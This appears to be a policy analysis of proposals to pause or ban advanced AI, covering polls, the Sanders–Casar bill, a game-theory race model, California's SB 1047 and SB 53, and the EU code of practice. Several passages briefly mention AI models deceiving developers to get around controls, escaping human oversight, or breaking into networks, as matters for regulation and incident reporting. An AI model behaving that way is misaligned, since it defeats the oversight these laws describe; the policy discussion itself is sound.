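Age, gender, income and other personal characteristics explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in support. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20 to 28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. Among people who were otherwise alike, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing and 0.59 higher on support for banning.

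This result seems to reflect correctness, but the risk score also includes some self-interest. It averages four beliefs: that AI will probably cause extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Respondents agreed more that AI might harm future generations (5.07) than that it might harm them personally (4.39). The average doesn't show which belief accounts for the result.

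The result on trust in government is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Bullock and colleagues report that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but this link appears only when the analysis compares people with the same trust in companies and AI. In the raw data, their index of trust in government is almost unrelated to support for slowing (a correlation of −0.05) or banning (−0.01). On the one question in the index that asked how far people trusted governments, those with more trust supported slowing less (−0.28). The other two questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the positive link may reflect a belief that regulation would work. That would make it more similar to the climate results than to a finding about fairness.

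The Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a pause, called for a prohibition in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* sought to ban the development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence before it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but the poll they cite dates from May 2023 and concerns whether AI threatens humanity.

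### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders had already tried to halt AI development indirectly in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, describes the moratorium as "a reasonable pause" in AI development. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

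Its main parts, as the sponsors and news reports describe them, are:

- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.
- A pause in the development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written safety rules.
- Federal approval before any company releases an advanced model.
- A federal charter for companies that build advanced AI, which would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities.
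- Bans on particular capabilities, including helping to design nuclear or biological weapons, escaping human oversight, and building new AI without people.
- Prison terms of up to 20 years. A company could also lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction.
- A national policy of seeking international agreements, and of using tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

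Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that Sanders modelled the penalties on laws against developing nuclear weapons unlawfully.

The bill's reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. Under the first definition, the permanent ban might have covered a product already on the market. The 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation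 to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity.

The bill's pause has no fixed length. It would end when officials had staffed a new department and finished its rules, which could take years. The department would then have to approve each new model, so the pause covers the time until mandatory testing is ready. Because companies could not keep building in the meantime, they would have a reason to want the department running quickly. But a slow or hostile administration could prolong the pause by doing nothing.

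### Who endorsed it and who opposed it

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

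Endorsements like these are better evidence of conviction than poll answers, because an employee who publicly supports halting their employer's main business risks their career and the value of any shares they hold. But two employees' endorsements are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

The sponsors appeal to both correctness and fairness. Sanders calls AI an existential threat and objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Someone who cares mainly about who holds power might support the bill even if they thought the extinction risk was exaggerated.

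Opponents mostly point to the benefits that a ban would prevent. On the day of the announcement, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" and said it would mean losing benefits such as faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower prices (ITIF 2026). Polls on a pause seldom mention these benefits to ordinary people.

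President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning. He wanted "superintelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thought "artificial" sounded fake.

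Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council a few hours after the sponsors introduced the bill. Both said their companies were prepared to slow down if safety required it. This is much weaker than supporting the bill, because each company would still decide for itself when to slow down, whereas the bill would leave that decision to federal officials.

Sanders and Casar want the bill to be a priority if Democrats win both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Even then, Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Democrats are also divided on how far to go, and several of the party's possible presidential candidates have proposed milder plans.

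### Why one poll found 68 per cent and another 52

Polls on a pause have offered quite different choices, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Poll | What respondents considered | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67 | 16 |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68 | 25 |
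| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing or pausing to understand the risks | Nearly 80 | |
| CNBC, October 2026 | A pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continuing so as not to fall behind China | 52 | 32 |

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. According to Common Dreams, the firm released the results on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors published the bill. Respondents judged a short description that did not mention prison terms or federal charters. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans.

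CNBC's poll ran from 14 to 18 October. Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies interviewed 1,000 registered voters, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. A pause led by 20 points, less than half the 43-point lead in the earlier poll.

Part of the gap comes from people with no clear answer, who made up 7 per cent of the Data for Progress poll and 16 per cent of CNBC's. Without them, support is 73 per cent (68 ÷ 93) in the first poll and 62 per cent (52 ÷ 84) in the second, so a gap of 11 points remains.

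The rest is most likely because CNBC gave respondents a reason to continue. Opposing a bill can feel like opposing safety, but keeping up with China gives people a respectable reason to do so. The AI Policy Institute's questions on a ban showed how much answers depend on the alternative offered. Balara reported that when Fox News set the same worry about China against a careful approach, which is milder than a pause, only 2 in 10 chose to race. Some voters who would accept caution apparently reject a complete stop.

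CNBC's pause also depended on Congress, which many voters may expect to take years to act. Trump's speech at the UN came between the two polls and may have changed some Republicans' views. Among supporters of his MAGA movement, 55 per cent told CNBC that companies should continue and 27 per cent wanted a pause. These are Trump's most committed supporters, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 63 per cent support among all Republicans in September. A pollster could separate the effect of China from the effect of time by mentioning China to a random half of respondents.

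Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* shows that 67 per cent of respondents favoured a pause a year before the bill, 36 per cent strongly and 31 per cent somewhat. The question opened with the statement that some experts had proposed the pause, which may have increased support, and included no argument against it.

Quinnipiac's figure is the highest because it combines two answers. 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, reports that nearly 80 per cent wanted AI development to slow down or pause. Sada El-Balad reports that 30 per cent in the same poll wanted a pause, so about half of all adults presumably wanted only a slowdown. A pause no longer has majority support when respondents can choose a slowdown instead.

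In the same poll, 69 per cent thought it important to stay competitive with China, while 81 per cent put safety ahead of innovation. The Associated Press and NORC found a similar order of priorities. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 8 in 10 adults in their poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

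### The race argument

One argument against a pause is that China might not stop. If only the United States stopped, China would gain the lead and somebody would still build the dangerous system. China can reason the same way about the United States, so both countries keep going even if both would be safer stopping. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which had announced plans for superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion.

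This argument is partly about facts, since it implies that a pause would not prevent the harm. It also suits companies that would lose money by stopping, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it wrong. Bengio told the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices" and that companies' claims to be trapped in it deserved no deference.

Sanders's answer to the race argument is a treaty. He compares AI to nuclear weapons and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. But his bill would pause American development at once, without waiting for China to agree. The race argument is much stronger against a pause by one country than against a joint pause, and the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how much stronger.

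### A model with two states

Two of the seven researchers behind the model work at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been through peer review. The model has two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. There are three outcomes:

- A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1.
- A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
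- In a catastrophe, both states get −*C*. A *C* of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on *σ*, which stands for uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is low, a small head start nearly decides the race. For a state that wins with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

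*p* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the state's own safety level and *r* is its rival's. Each is 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. The formula then gives one state these payoffs.

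| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the race argument holds. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. When *C* is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

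In the middle case, where *C* is 3, a state does best by copying its rival. If both have paused or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust", because the outcome depends on what each state believes the other will do.

A state keeps to a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^−*B*) × *q* − 1

where *s* is the safety level of a race (0.85), *q* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *B* is (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*. With the values above, the threshold is 1.6. A similar formula gives the point at which a state would pause even though its rival is racing, and that threshold is 8.9.

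Pausing alone requires a much higher *C* because it removes so little of the danger. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one stops, the other usually wins, and the chance is still about 12 per cent. The state that stops gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by less than three percentage points.

Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or the technology is more uncertain. If *W* is 0.7, they are 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* is 1 but *σ* is 0.2, they are 0.8 and 2.2.

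A gap in capability lowers the thresholds for the leader and raises them for the state behind. Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both states raced. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the leader does better to pause even if its rival races, because it still wins 81 per cent of the time. The rival keeps racing against a paused leader unless *C* is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". If the United States has a large lead, pausing could be in its interest, but it could not count on China to pause too.

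### What the model means by a pause

The model's weakest assumption is that one state still wins after a pause. When both states "pause", one of them later builds superintelligence safely, and each expects half the payoff from winning. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, and very different from the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which nobody would win.

The calculation changes if a pausing state really stops and its racing rival is then certain to win. With *W* still at 1, the state that stopped gets −0.15*C*, because it loses and still faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it had raced too, it would have got 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however terrible the catastrophe, so on these assumptions the opponents of a unilateral halt are right.

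A mutual halt can still hold, depending on how satisfied each state is with the status quo. If a state values the status quo at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat, it will keep to the halt when *C* is at least 2.3. If it values the status quo at only 0.2, perhaps because it expects to decline without superintelligence, *C* must be at least 4.3. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put *C* above both figures. This change therefore weakens the case for a treaty less than the case for pausing first and negotiating afterwards.

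A treaty also needs a way to detect cheating, which the model leaves out. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a moratorium could be unworkable even if it served both sides. They also treat each state as a single actor, although a president who faces an election may care more about this year's economy than about a disaster ten years away.

The model's result depends on how high governments believe *C*, the cost of losing control, to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing the 2023 letter, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and predates 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In his speech to the UN, he compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he has repeatedly called a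 hoax. American voters may have raised their estimate of *C* since 2023, but the president's appears to be low, and he would be the one to negotiate with China.

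## State laws: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it once it was law. SB 53 requires much less of the companies, which explains much of the warmer response, but not all of it. Companies that faced similar costs in 2024 took different sides, and OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047, that a state had written it, applies to SB 53 as well.

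### The two bills, clause by clause

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (a plan for testing the model and limiting its dangers). Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a biological or similar weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

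SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
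| Testing | Assess the model before release and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Follow one's own published framework and summarise the results at release |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state can sue for damages | No new duty of care |
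| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 legally binds large developers to their own frameworks, which used to be voluntary promises. It is not quite a testing mandate, because a developer whose framework promises only weak tests can comply by running weak tests. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves, would have had independent auditors check every year from 2030 whether developers were following their frameworks, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote.

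For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. By contrast, SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 53 minutes. If delaying a launch would cost such a company more than $1 million, a single fine gives it no reason to wait, even if it is certain to be caught.

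SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, which is that a large developer can be fined for a missing document or a misleading statement even if nobody is hurt. SB 1047's large fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other breaches of its testing rules, the attorney general would mostly have had to seek a court order.

### What the companies objected to

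One objection to SB 1047 was that the state could not sensibly order companies to pass tests that nobody yet knew how to design. Meta wrote to Wiener in June 2024, before the last major amendments, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes its letter as criticising "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

Anthropic (2024) made much the same point in a July 2024 letter, saying that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It saw a substantial risk that state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

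Business groups put the case more strongly. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its veto request, objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". These objections are hard to reconcile with the bill's wording. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that even an earlier version required only "reasonable assurance" and made clear that this did not mean full certainty. The final version required "reasonable care". However, a separate clause gave the chamber some basis for its objections, because it banned release whenever an unreasonable risk remained, however careful the developer had been.

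OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that a state would be making the rules. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them, and that states would compete for the few available experts. The objection was partly about fairness, since it questioned whether California was the proper body to act, and partly that state rules would work less well than federal ones. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

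Meta also objected on grounds of fairness. Government Technology reports that the company complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", because a developer might have to answer for what other people did with its model. Anthropic disagreed. It accepted that nobody should blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack planned on the laptop, but argued that developers can train an AI system to refuse to help, and so have a duty to the public to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

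Companies seldom admit to opposing a rule because it would cost them money, and opponents of SB 1047 mostly warned of harm to California instead. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech". The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them, but many startups build on free models such as Meta's Llama and would have been hurt if the bill made Meta stop releasing them. Wiener answered that technology companies had made similar threats over the state's 2018 privacy law but stayed.

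The Markup also found that the large companies had said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Their silence is not good evidence of support, because a company that dislikes such protections has good reason not to attack them in public. Anthropic, which did comment in detail, wanted the protections narrowed.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic's July letter lists the changes that would have won the company's support, so readers can check its requests against both bills.

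| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the content of the safety plan to the developer | Partly | Yes |
| Create no new regulator for frontier models | Partly | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud-computing customers | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | No | Yes |
| Remove the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | No | Yes |
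| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees | No | Yes |
| Count a poor safety plan against a developer after a catastrophe | Yes | No |

Wiener accepted some of the requests in August 2024. He told TechCrunch he believed he had dealt with the core concerns of Anthropic and many others, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain. It still worried that state rules would push auditors away from the main safety questions and the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred.

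Anthropic changed its position after legislators made the changes it had requested, so its July objections were probably sincere. But it could have had more than one reason for the requests. A 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is easier to meet than a 72-hour one, and it may also be better for safety, as Anthropic claimed, if a short deadline distracts the people handling the emergency.

Anthropic was willing to share liability if a catastrophe happened and its own safety plan had fallen short (last row of the table). This clause could be the most expensive in SB 1047 for a frontier developer, and SB 53 left it out.

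Even so, the clause might have suited Anthropic. A court could have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care partly by comparing its plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that believed its plan was the best in the industry could expect its rivals to be more exposed to liability. But after a disaster, Anthropic would still have been worse off with the clause than without it, so the offer is better evidence of conviction than a general statement in favour of safety.

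### Why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he maintained that the state had a role in the matter. But he argued that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

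These are all judgements about correctness, but the first applies almost as well to SB 53, the law he signed. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test limits its main duties to even fewer companies. The legislature admits in the law's findings that smaller developers' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future.

Newsom could reply that leaving out small models matters less in a disclosure law, which is not presented as making any model safe. After the veto, he had also set up a working group of academics and industry experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit its findings. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

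Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the legislature's last amendments. It still thought federal rules would be better, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill and that large business and technology groups remained opposed. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to a similar European or federal scheme. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards matching state and federal rules and Meta called it a positive step. Most of the industry, then, was willing to live under the law but had not wanted it.

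### Does cost explain who supported what?

SB 53 was less burdensome than SB 1047 for every developer, and most developers viewed it more favorably, as self-interest would predict. Meta is the clearest example. SB 1047's duty to prevent harm from copies of a model would have been harder for Meta to meet than for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because Meta can't control what people do with Llama once they have downloaded it. SB 53 contains no general duty to prevent such harm. SB 1047's shutdown clause was less of a problem for Meta, because the final text covered only copies under the developer's control.

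The split in 2024 is harder to explain by cost. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already adopted safety frameworks similar to the protocol that SB 1047 required, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such frameworks. Google also sells computing power, so it would have had to check its customers' identities, but OpenAI had no such business and kept its leading models on servers it controlled. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore faced roughly the same duties and costs, yet OpenAI opposed the amended bill on the same day that Anthropic cautiously favoured it.

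Anthropic may also have had a broader self-interest in backing a safety bill. It presents itself as the safety-minded laboratory, so its support may help it win customers and staff. It also complained that some competitors had no safety plan and that others were vague about theirs, so a law would have imposed on them a cost that Anthropic already bore. But a company that sincerely thought such plans necessary would also want its competitors to have them. Anthropic's conduct in 2024 is consistent with sincere belief, broader self-interest and concern about the cost of individual clauses, though that cost seems to have affected which amendments it wanted more than whether it wanted a law at all.

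The burden of SB 1047 probably mattered more to OpenAI than its letter suggested. If its decisive objection in 2024 was that a state should not regulate frontier models, it had nearly the same reason to oppose SB 53. SB 53 partly met this objection by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. But no such federal rules existed when Newsom signed the bill, so OpenAI was accepting a state law in the meantime.

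### What donors paid for

Political donations are better evidence of what companies and their leaders want than letters are, because donors lose the money whether or not their side wins. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates). It opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws and wants a single national standard. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups, which focus on state elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

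The sums are far too large to be about SB 53 itself. Leading the Future's total for 2025 is 125 times the law's maximum fine. Its donors are more likely worried about stricter future laws, or about having to follow different rules in many states. Anthropic wants regulation enough to donate money for it, but the donation doesn't show whether it wants to benefit the public or itself.

New York's RAISE Act was an early target. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban, but developers still have to report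 incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the amended law. Leading the Future had chosen the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. OpenAI's president, Brockman, was funding the campaign against Bores with his own money. His donations don't prove that OpenAI's public support was insincere, but someone who relied only on the company's statements would not have known about them.

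Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than over AI safety. Campaigns usually choose attacks they expect to work, so this suggests that the group did not expect opposition to AI rules to win many votes, which fits the polls showing large majorities for testing. A group that had received money from Anthropic spent $450,000 supporting Bores.

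### Compliance with SB 53 and the return of audits

There is little public evidence of whether companies comply with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have safety frameworks online, but they had published versions before the law required it. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. The office must publish summaries of these reports starting in January 2027, without naming companies.

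The summary may also leave out events that most people would call serious. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic harm occurs. The developer must also report deception by a model, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's network without hurting anybody, the developer might not have to report it.

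The best-known dispute so far began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods.

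The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may well be right about what its framework meant. Its defense is informative either way, because Hurd treats the excuses that actors offer as evidence of how they see a rule. OpenAI defended itself by interpreting its framework instead of dismissing it as a voluntary document. The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53, since the company that wrote the framework interprets it first and no independent auditor has to check that interpretation.

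Audits became an issue again in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic backed two more California measures on outside checks of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, so most of the direct burden would fall on auditors. The first version of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI systems under state supervision and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A company could support that version because it trusted outside evaluators or because it wanted the legal protection.

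Anthropic's support for outside checks was consistent with its August 2024 letter. In that letter, the company named third-party auditors as one way to keep rules flexible, and its complaint was about how the state would direct them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a recurring cost that SB 53 does not impose on developers. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had better-established practices. The Illinois audits would not be premature by that timetable.

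## The EU code of practice: who signed and who refused

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety plans they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice detailing one way to meet this requirement. Meta refused to sign the code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and most other leading Western developers signed all of it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can do so by other means.

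### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models to the class.

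CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for these providers under Article 55 of the Act: they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those that come from a model's development, sale or use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*.

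The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", under the second paragraph of *Article 55*. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

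### The safety and security chapter

Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Its drafting chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chapter contains ten commitments, which amount to the following steps:

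1. The developer writes a framework for assessing and reducing risk, and reviews it at least once a year.
2. It identifies the risks that its model might pose. Four are compulsory, as the talk *The EU Code of Practice* stresses: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk, mainly by evaluating the model. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.
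4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it set in advance with a margin for error. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead.
5. It adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protects the model against theft.
6. It gives a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time of release. The full version can follow up to 15 working days later if the developer supplies an interim report on time.
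7. It makes particular managers and staff responsible for each risk, keeps records and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The European code is closer to mandatory testing than SB 53, which a developer can satisfy with a weak plan. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that signatories to the code promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a weak plan would itself break the code. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. They set their own level of acceptable risk and judge whether their model meets it.

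The code also provides for more outside testing than the Act clearly requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55, however, does not mention outside experts, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough.

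### What the companies gave as reasons

Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on it. The number of signatories overstates support for the safety chapter, because many of them probably have no model powerful enough to be covered by it. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, could sign without expecting to have to test a model for weapons risks.

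Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, and that this would hold back frontier AI development in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint that the code went beyond the Act is a claim of unfairness, because it implies that the drafters used powers legislators had not given them. The passage on outside evaluators gives the complaint some basis. His warning about European AI is about whether the rules are right, since they might do more harm than good if they kept useful models out of Europe.

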